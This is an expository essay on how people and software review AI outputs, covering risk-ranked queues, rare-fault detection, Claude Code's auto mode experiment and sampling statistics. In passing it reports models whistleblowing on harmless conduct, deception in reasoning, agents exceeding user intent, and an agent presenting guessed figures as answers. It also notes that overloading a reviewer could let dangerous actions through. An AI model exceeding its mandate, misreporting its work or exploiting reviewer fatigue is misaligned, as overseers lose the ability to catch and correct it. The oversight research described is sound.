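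A risk-ranked queue depends on how its judge scores risk. Anthropic examined cases in which a model reported its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. Some models did this even in scenarios where the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as a company releasing clean water into the sea. A judge that checked only whether the model had reported someone would give a sensible warning and an absurd one the same score, so a person has to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

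Even the flagged records can be too many to read. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a model to look for deception in the reasoning its systems produced before answering, in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The monitoring model flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model. Even at the lower rate, a million responses would produce 21,000 flags, so people would need to sample them or rank them again.

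Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by similarity (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts mostly read the descriptions, which protects users' privacy and lets a few people survey a very large number of conversations. The paper applies the method to a million conversations.

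Grouping conversations can reveal problems nobody defined in advance. With Clio, Anthropic found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless by itself. Clio also revealed mistakes by Anthropic's other safety filters, which had sometimes missed harmful material in translation requests and flagged fights in Dungeons & Dragons. Clio is less suited to finding rare events. To protect privacy, it leaves out groups with too few users, so a single conversation in which the model did something alarming might never appear.

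### What a scorer never learns

A risk model usually improves by learning from reviewers' decisions, but reviewers mostly decide on items the model has sent them. Avadhanula and colleagues state that Meta learns a post's true severity only if a person reviews it.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a fault, and a scorer gives 60 of the faulty ones high scores and the other 40 scores near zero. Reviewers read the 500 highest-scoring transcripts and find all 60. The developer then retrains the scorer on the reviewers' decisions. It learns to give fewer false alarms, so next time reviewers confirm a larger share of its flags. The scorer has improved by that measure, but people still haven't seen any of the other 40 faulty transcripts. The filters on AI-written Community Notes have the same weakness, because raters never see the drafts that the filters block.

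Meta's system tries to correct for this by exploring. When reviewers have checked few posts in a model's score range, the system adds a bonus to that model's weight. A new rule therefore gets extra weight until people have reviewed enough of the posts it flags, and then the bonus shrinks. According to Avadhanula and colleagues, WPIE had not explored new kinds of violation enough.

The formula limits this exploration. The system multiplies the score by the weight and bonus together, so a post that gets zero from every model stays at zero, however large the bonus. The system can therefore test whether a model was right to flag a post, but it can't find harmful posts that no model flags. Users' reports may still bring such posts to a reviewer, and random samples would find some of them.

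Meta also estimates how common violations are by labelling samples of what people see, and these estimates depend on who does the labelling. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because of changes to reviewers' training and working methods. Meta is starting to use AI for this measurement. If similar models choose posts for review and label the samples, they could overlook the same violations in both tasks, and the estimate would be too low.

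### What flags did on Wikipedia

This assumes that a flag changes what reviewers do. That is hard to show from ordinary records, because flagged items are usually worse than the rest and reviewers might have acted on them anyway. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) found a way to separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the item's quality on Wikipedia.

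Wikipedia's volunteer moderators can watch a list of recent edits on which software highlights those that a model scores above a fixed threshold for likely damage. If the threshold is 0.70, the software highlights an edit that scores 0.701 but not one that scores 0.699, although the two are probably about equally bad. If the rate at which moderators undo edits jumps at the threshold, the highlighting is therefore the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. It is a quasi-experiment because the threshold substitutes for random assignment.

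Moderators undid edits more often when they were flagged, and the increase was especially large for established editors, whose edits they might otherwise have trusted. Without flags, moderators often rely on clues about the editor, such as whether they have an account or a profile page. This can lead moderators to watch newcomers too closely and miss damage by everyone else. The flags seem to have drawn some of their attention to the edits themselves.

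The study compares edits close to the thresholds, so it can't show how a flag would affect decisions about edits that were obviously fine or obviously vandalism. It also doesn't show whether flags made moderators notice edits or persuaded them that the edits were bad. Other editors were less likely to reverse moderators' decisions on flagged edits. That could mean the moderators had made better decisions, or that people were reluctant to disagree with the software. In the second case, a new model trained on moderators' decisions would learn some of the old model's mistakes as if people had confirmed them.

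## Do pay, training and instructions remove the effects of position and load?

Besides paying a reviewer, training her and telling her to clear the queue, an employer can assign her items one at a time, stop her from moving on until she has opened each one, check a sample of her decisions, and hide what her colleagues decided about the same item. If these measures work, the findings about Digg and Twitter hardly apply to her.

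Some of the effects disappear for a paid reviewer. She can't leave when she gets bored or copy votes she can't see, and it makes no difference whose posts she follows.

But it is easier to make a reviewer open an item than to make her think about it. Software can record that a document was on her screen for 40 seconds, but not whether she was reading it. Her attention could still depend on when in the day she sees the item and how many others she has to review. Unlike Digg's users, she may also have a queue in which nearly every item is fine. After approving 200 harmless items in a row, she may read the next one less carefully, or need more evidence that something is wrong with it.

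### Paying people to look

The people who read Lerman and Hogg's science stories were paid but still showed strong position bias. However, they earned only a few cents and could choose what to read, so a salary for assigned work might reduce the bias more.

What the employer pays for also matters. If 2% of items are faulty and reviewers earn a bonus for accuracy, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time. A careful colleague who catches 80% of the faults but wrongly rejects 2% of the sound items is right only 97.6% of the time and earns a smaller bonus.

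Paying people specifically for finding rare targets seems to work better. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people searching for a rare target earned money for correct answers and lost money for missing it. These payments and penalties reduced the disadvantage of rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Money can therefore reduce the problem without removing it, at least in laboratory searches.

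### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which paid people decided whether to approve an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running most commands. The experiment compared this approach with the newer "auto mode", in which a model checks each risky type of action instead of the user.

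Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

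The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

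The second column of figures is the most worrying because it shows that testers rarely caught what the software missed. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, testers stopped only 6, or about 5%. Running both checks would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than auto mode stopped by itself. These testers weren't asked to catch the software's mistakes, and people given that job might have done better.

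Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like the effect of load, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, some of the decline could come from differences between testers, because those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

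The experiment has other limits. A tester who knew the environment was artificial could reasonably have assumed that nothing valuable was at risk. Nobody had told the testers to look out for dangerous commands, so the result applies to people who are paid but given no such instruction. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was changing the default.

The report of the experiment gives no false alarm rate either, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rate for the version it tested, which blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones from the company's staff. But that version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote in the same account that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully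 checks every action by hand.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming things and that auto mode is better than constantly asking them to. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have given the agent different work from those who chose auto mode.

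### Plans and permission requests

In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't approve everything an agent shows them.

The gap doesn't measure carelessness, because most permission requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. People may also reject a plan because they want something different. But plans are easier to review, because each one describes the whole job and they need approval less often. A request to run one command may make little sense unless the reviewer remembers what the agent is trying to do.

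Many users had already chosen to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and most of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these people, the alternative to auto mode was no review at all.

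### What people see after the change

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026, except where users or administrators had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. This changes much of what users see, because actions that the check classifies as safe go ahead without a request for approval. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

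The user therefore sees a short list of requests selected by software. This could help, because each request is more likely to deserve attention. But she gets no request about actions the check wrongly allows, and can find them only in the record or the finished work.

The user could have judged some of these actions well herself. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its earlier account, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user can tell better than any model whether she meant that. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

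### The last file in a code review

Software developers who review each other's code resemble a directed reviewer more closely than the testers did. They know that finding bugs is part of the job, and they usually see a proposed change (a pull request) as a list of files in alphabetical order. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a file's place in this list affects how well people review it.

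The researchers first looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Files near the top of a pull request received more comments, even after adjusting for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and whether the file was a test. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, though, since a reviewer can read a file carefully and find nothing to say.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 106 people, 72 of whom said they were software developers. They told each person to review a change to five short files as they normally would. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants. One bug was a missed "corner case" that gave customers at one membership level the wrong discount. The other was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program run on into the next step and charge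 the wrong shipping cost.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the corner case, coming last cut the odds of detection by 64%. (Odds are the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who didn't, so the percentage who found it fell by less than 64%.) People also found the missing break less often when it came last, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps some bugs stand out enough for a tired reader to spot, although the experiment had only one bug of each kind.

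Participants also kept the first file on screen for longer, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. More experienced reviewers were not significantly better at finding either bug. About three-quarters of participants said that position had not affected them.

These participants had less at stake than an employee would. The researchers gave $5 to charity for each valid participant and nothing to the participants, and nobody depended on the code. Most of the 372 people who opened the experiment don't appear in the results, mainly because they didn't finish. Those who remained were probably more conscientious, so the effect on the corner case is more striking.

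### Does file order matter in practice?

If position has a large effect on review, reviewers should miss more bugs in files lower in the list. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a bug as missed if the next pull request to change the same file fixed a bug in it. By this measure, reviewers missed bugs in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and missed bugs was only 0.022.

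Even this small difference may not come from position. A file can be thirtieth only in a pull request with at least 30 files, and such large changes may differ in other ways. Alphabetical order also tends to put similar kinds of file together. The measure counts files as buggy too readily, because it identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in developers' notes, and a fix may concern a fault that arose elsewhere. It counted more than half of all files as buggy, which could make a real effect of position hard to see.

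Developers also don't have to review files in the order listed. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to begin with the largest changes or the files mentioned in the description. Later tests might also catch some of the bugs that reviewers miss in files at the bottom of the list. So the experiment and the records may both be right, because position can affect whether one person finds one bug without making much difference to a whole project.

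The effect of load was clearer. Each extra file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60%. But the rate of missed bugs was lower for changes to ten files (35.1%) than for changes to two or three files (above 60%) or more than twenty (above 59%). Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. They also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so a large number of comments is poor evidence of a thorough review.

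### Faults that hardly ever occur

Code reviewers find something to comment on fairly often, but someone who watches a well-behaved AI system may go days without seeing a serious fault. Serious faults are then harder to catch when they do occur. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare things the low-prevalence effect.

A 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this effect by varying how often a target appeared in the images that people searched. According to Kunar and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe describes a later version with X-rays of luggage in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

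These volunteers had no training, and their mistakes put no one in danger. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer are much closer to the reviewers described in the objection. They have years of training, know what they are looking for, and must reach a decision on every case. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested such radiologists at work.

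Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old cases, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The hospital handled so many scans that these cases raised the share with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each radiologist saw about eight of the test cases, and none reported recognising one as a test. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours.

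The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the special session, where they knew that cancers were common. All six readers in that session found seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. Most of the missed cancers were therefore visible to someone with the right training. The radiologists also raised false alarms on fewer of the healthy cases at work, 20% compared with 27% in the special session, but that difference could be due to chance.

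The radiologists in the special session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made the radiologists less careful, if anything, and so can't explain why they did better. But people may concentrate harder when they know researchers will mark their answers. A cleaner test would need a clinic where half the patients had cancer, or a laboratory study with thousands of extra scans.

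The effect may be worse for even rarer things. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on about 200 million searches in the phone game Airport Scanner. Players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the rarest. They were playing for fun, so the figures don't apply directly to professionals. Still, an AI system's most dangerous outputs may well be rarer than cancers in a screening clinic.

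### Can instructions make people more suspicious?

Research offers more support for the view that people miss rare targets because they need stronger evidence before they raise the alarm than for the view that they can't tell the targets from harmless things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), found that rarity makes people readier to answer that nothing is there, but found no consistent loss in their ability to tell the difference. People also tend to give up searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

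Instructions can make people more suspicious, which is partly good news for employers. Kunar and colleagues asked untrained volunteers to look for cancers in 500 breast scans, 20 of which contained one. After each part of the task, they falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. Those volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they got no better at telling scans with cancer from scans without it. Each false alarm takes up someone's time, so more suspicious reviewers need a larger review budget.

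Wolfe doubts that people can overcome the effect by reminding themselves that the task is important. But in another of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, volunteers missed fewer cancers when the researchers first emphasised the medical importance of the search. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference to how many cancers volunteers missed, though it did help a different group search for letters. Radiologists already know how important their work is, and those in Boston still missed 30% of the test cancers. A reminder might do more for someone approving an agent's commands, who may not have thought of it as safety work.

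Instructions could also make reviewers focus too narrowly. If an employer tells them to watch for leaked passwords, they might overlook deleted files. An earlier code review experiment, cited by Fregnan and colleagues, suggests that this risk may be small. When a comment pointed out one bug, reviewers didn't overlook other kinds of bugs, and the comment reminded them of problems they didn't usually look for.

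### What training adds

Trained people seem to search differently. In a press release, Duke University (2013) reported laboratory tests on 206 airport security professionals, who searched more carefully and much more slowly than students and other members of the public. The tests can't separate the effect of training from that of selection, since people who like careful work may be more likely to become screeners and stay in the job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained screeners, too, are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even though airports plant test items and retrain screeners who miss too many.

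Training and a sense of purpose may help people more with long sessions than with rare targets. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that performance, which often declines over time in laboratory tasks, may not do so when professionals read breast scans. They put this down to the readers' motivation to find disease. If they are right, the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers was not inevitable, and reviewers who understood and cared about the risk might maintain their standard for much longer.

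A recent experiment also suggests that attention plays a larger role in the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

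If so, employers could act on this by making the job less monotonous, even if they can't make faults more common. But the researchers didn't control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could partly explain the link. Participants were also paid £12 to search for Ts, which is far duller than most professional review.

### A clearer record of what the agent did

An employer could give reviewers better tools instead of trying to change how they pay attention. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

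In the first study, people used the ordinary display while the agent carried out several tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had guessed the child price because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six users noticed. Participants found the records long and repetitive.

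The second study compared three kinds of summary. People judged 57% of answers correctly with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 77% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People took longer with the checklist, and each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is only rough. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's steps looked reasonable, but an agent can follow reasonable steps and still copy the wrong number from a page.

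The researchers then built a new display around the checklist and linked each point to its evidence. In the third study, participants did four tasks with the old display and four with the new one, judging whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Because participants were looking for errors and errors were common, the job should have been much easier than Anthropic's test.

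With the new display, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271. Overall accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 72.9% for the old display, a difference of two judgements out of 48 that the researchers don't consider meaningful. Judging by the reported averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the whole gain came from accepting two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old display.

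When reviewers accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at an average of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed, because a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy, but it does show that an employer shouldn't judge a display by how fast or confident its reviewers become.

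### Speed targets

Pay can also create a pressure to work quickly that Digg's users never felt. An employer that pays for reviewers' time will want to know how much work they do. It can easily count the items they finish, but not the faults they miss, so it may be tempted to set a target for the number of items finished.

Such a target can favour approval even if the employer doesn't intend it to. Suppose a reviewer must check 120 letters in six hours, or one every three minutes. She can approve a letter with one click, but reporting a fault takes 15 minutes of writing. Each report uses the time allowed for five letters, which gives her a reason to approve doubtful letters when she is busy. Volunteers on a social media site may also be careless, but they have no target that penalises them for taking longer.

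This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared reviewers who had a speed target with reviewers who didn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did show a timer that turned red after five minutes, but with both displays. Companies do face commercial pressure to work quickly. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests, so a company that went back to manual approval might have to accept less output.

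An employer that set a minimum time for each item would slow reviewers down, but wouldn't necessarily make them more careful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues made people respond more slowly, those people found no more of the rare targets. The airport screeners were slow and careful, but they may have been slow because they were searching thoroughly. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that nothing was there.

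## How should a fixed amount of review time be spent?

Training and better displays help a reviewer only with the outputs she sees, so an employer with a fixed amount of review time also has to decide which outputs to show her.

Suppose a company's AI systems produce 10,000 outputs a day and its reviewers can read 200. Sixty outputs are faulty. Forty have familiar faults. A risk score ranks 36 of these in its top 150 and the other four between 151st and 200th. The remaining 20 share a hidden fault, and the score never ranks them highly, perhaps because nobody knew of the fault when the company built the score. For now, suppose reviewers notice every fault in the outputs they read.

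### Four ways to spend 200 reviews

The company could spend all its review time on the outputs with the highest risk scores. Reviewers would then find all 40 familiar faults every day but would never find the hidden one.

If the company picked 200 outputs at random, each output would have a 2% chance of review. Reviewers would find less than one familiar fault a day on average, but would have a 33% chance each day of finding at least one case of the hidden fault.

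A quota for each source ensures that reviewers check some outputs from every team, product and agent. Suppose one day's outputs come from 20 sources and reviewers read ten random outputs from each. If all 20 hidden cases come from a small source that produced 100 outputs, reviewers have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If they all come from a source that produced 5,000, the chance is only 4%, because reviewers still read just ten of its outputs.

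The company could also review whatever its users report, which works for faults that users can see. Someone who asks for a contract summary will notice if it is in the wrong language, but probably not if it leaves out an important clause. If users report 200 outputs a day, including a quarter of the familiar faults and one in 20 of the hidden ones, reviewers have a 64% chance of seeing a hidden case each day. That chance falls to zero if users can't recognise the hidden fault at all.

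The table compares these policies with a mixed one, which assigns 150 reviews to the highest-scoring outputs and 50 to a random sample of the other 9,850. The comparison assumes that familiar faults are equally common in every source.

| Use of the 200 reviews | Familiar faults found per day (of 40) | Hidden faults found per day (of 20) | Chance of finding a hidden fault in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
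| Highest risk scores | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Random sample | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Ten from each of 20 sources | 0.8 | 2 (small source) or 0.04 (large source) | 90% or 4% |
| Users' reports | 10 | 1 | 64% |
| 150 highest scores, 50 random | 36 | 0.1 | 10% |

Over 30 days, the mixed policy misses 120 familiar faults that reviewing only the top scores would catch, or four a day, and finds about three hidden ones. That is a worse result if each find counts only once. But *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out that AI errors are correlated across cases, unlike one person's idiosyncratic mistakes, and recommends giving a random fraction of cases a full human review so that such errors don't go unexamined. Once reviewers have found one hidden fault, the company can look for others like it and correct the score. Catching even five of the 20 hidden cases a day this way would more than make up for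 the four familiar ones missed.

### Risk, value and unequal quotas

The output with the highest risk score isn't always the best one to review, because a reviewer may be unable to do much about the fault or may need an hour to confirm it. Makhijani and colleagues describe a measure at Facebook called review value, which weighs the bad experiences a review is likely to prevent against the cost and effort of doing it. If one output takes 20 minutes to check and others that are just as risky and harmful take two minutes each, a reviewer does more good by checking ten of the quick ones.

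*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared ranking language model answers by risk with ranking them by value. When reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, the two rankings kept wrong answers from users almost equally well. The value ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

Risk can also guide testing before release, when developers can run the same scenario many times. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of AI agents on 70 airline customer-service scenarios. Their method favoured scenarios where a failure would do more harm or where earlier trials had failed, but still tried some about which little was known. Compared with spreading the trials evenly, it discovered five times as much per dollar and cut the share of the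 budget spent on scenarios that never failed from 34% to 2.8%. Its advantage shrank as the budget approached the total number of trials available, because ranking matters less when nearly every trial can be run.

Quotas can also be unequal. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer human reviews to groups of outputs where a model's ratings predict human ratings well. In an example with two groups, the model explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other. Unequal quotas reduced the number of human reviews needed by up to 12.9%. But the method estimates average quality, and a model that rates ordinary outputs accurately may still miss a rare fault.

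### How long does a random sample take?

Under the mixed policy, 20 of the 9,850 outputs outside the top 150 have the hidden fault, so a single random review has about a 0.2% chance of finding one. The chance that all 50 reviews in a day miss is 0.99797 to the power 50, or about 90%, which leaves about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Over 30 days, or 1,500 reviews, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 95%.

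In general, if p is the share of outputs with the fault, c is the catch rate and n is the number of random reviews,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − c × p)ⁿ

The formula treats each review as an independent draw, although nobody reviews the same output twice. The difference is negligible with a sample this small. The formula also assumes that the fault stays equally common throughout the month.

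We have assumed so far that reviewers always recognise the hidden fault when they see it, which is unrealistic. If they recognise it only half the time, each review has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and the chance of finding it within 30 days falls to 78%. Reviewers are especially likely to miss the fault here because nobody has told them what to look for.

By the same formula, a 95% chance of finding a fault requires roughly 3 ÷ (c × p) reviews. For the hidden fault, that is about 1,475 reviews if reviewers catch every instance they see, or 2,950 if they catch half. At 50 reviews a day, the first would take about 30 days and the second about 59. If the fault occurred only twice a day instead of 20 times, even perfect reviewers would need 295 days. A small random sample is therefore a good way to discover a fault that keeps recurring, but a poor defence against one that could do serious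 harm the first time it occurs.

### What a clean month would prove

Suppose reviewers check 1,500 random outputs and find no faults. If a share p of the outputs were faulty and reviewers caught every fault, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.2%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.2% of the outputs it sampled from are faulty. Statisticians approximate this limit as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of outputs reviewed, and call the shortcut the "rule of three".

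A limit of 0.2% of 9,850 is about 20 faulty outputs a day, so a completely clean month is just about compatible with the hidden fault in the example. If the catch rate is 50%, the limit doubles to 0.4%, or about 40 faulty outputs a day. A clean month also doesn't rule out serious faults.

### Estimating the overall fault rate

The company may also want to know how many of its 10,000 outputs are faulty. On most days under the mixed policy, reviewers find 36 faults among the top-scoring outputs and none in the random sample. Dividing 36 by the 200 outputs they read gives 18%, far above the true rate of 0.6%, because most of those outputs were chosen for being risky.

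The solution is to weight each reviewed output by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated number of faults = sum, over every fault found, of 1 ÷ (that output's chance of selection)

Reviewers always read the top 150 outputs, so each fault there counts once. They have a 1 in 197 chance of reading any other output, so each fault found in the random sample counts 197 times. The estimate is 36 faults on a day when the random sample contains none, and 233 when it contains one. Neither is close to the true figure of 60, but the estimate is unbiased, which means it averages 60 in the long run. This is because each fault outside the top 150 has a 1 in 197 chance of counting 197 times, so it counts once on average. If reviewers find four faults in the random sample over 30 days, the estimate for the month is about 62 faults a day.

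*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) says that this method requires every item's chance of selection to be known and greater than zero. It also says that items with a small chance of selection get large weights, which is why the estimate jumps so much from day to day. Its experiments use a version that divides by the total weight of the items drawn, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

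If the company spends all 200 reviews on the top scores, the hidden faults can never be selected, so weighting cannot add them to the estimate. The estimate is then 40 faults every day, and more data only makes the company more confident in the wrong number. Users' reports cause a different problem, because nobody knows how likely a user is to report any given output. Quotas work well as long as reviewers choose at random within each source. Each fault from the small source would then count ten times, and each fault from the large source 500 times.

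### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long divided its audits in a similar way. Each year it audits about 15,000 tax returns picked at random within groups based on income and tax credits. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a risk model that helps choose returns for its other audits.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could both catch under-reporting and estimate how much of it there is across all returns. They used records of random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew what an audit of each return had found. They simulated choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 under different policies. One policy, a weighted lottery, sorted returns into bands by predicted under-reporting and gave the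 riskier bands a better chance of selection.

The table shows how much unpaid tax each policy found and how well it estimated the average under-reporting. "Bias" is how far the estimates were off on average, and "spread" is how much they varied between runs.

| Policy | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
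| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 90% highest, 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 90% highest, 10% random, estimate from the random part | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced revenue by about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and cut the bias by more than half. The lottery nearly eliminated the bias with about the same loss of revenue.

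But an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one run. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 31% for the lottery, 19% for the policy that took only the highest predictions, and 10% for the model that used some random audits. An organisation that needs one good figure soon might prefer the model. Over many years, though, the lottery's errors would tend to cancel out, while a bias would remain. Henderson and colleagues add that many public bodies can't accept estimates that aren't guaranteed to be unbiased.

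The results also weaken one argument for random audits, because auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, and deliberate exploration did not raise revenue. Henderson and colleagues suggest that tax returns are so unpredictable that their model's errors produced a varied selection anyway, and they warn that this might not happen with a larger population. This accidental variety also wouldn't help find the hidden fault in the example, because that fault always gets a low score.

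Random audits also burden honest taxpayers. More than half of these audits found less than $200, and each one checks a return almost line by line. Random review of AI outputs may burden innocent people in a different way, since strangers can end up reading private conversations in which nothing went wrong.

### Can more review make things worse?

All these calculations assume that the catch rate stays the same however much reviewers read. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what would happen if it didn't. In the simulation, software scores each action that an AI agent proposes and sends the riskier ones to a person. The person's reliability depends on how many actions she has already reviewed:

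reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C)

The reviewer's reliability is 1 until she reaches her capacity, C. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of which counted as dangerous, and varied the share the software sent for review. A dangerous action could get through if the software allowed it or the reviewer missed it.

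| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending more actions for review helps at first, because some of them are dangerous and the software would otherwise have allowed them. Past a certain point, the additional actions are mostly harmless, and they tire the reviewer before she gets to the dangerous ones. Someone could also exploit this by deliberately overloading her.

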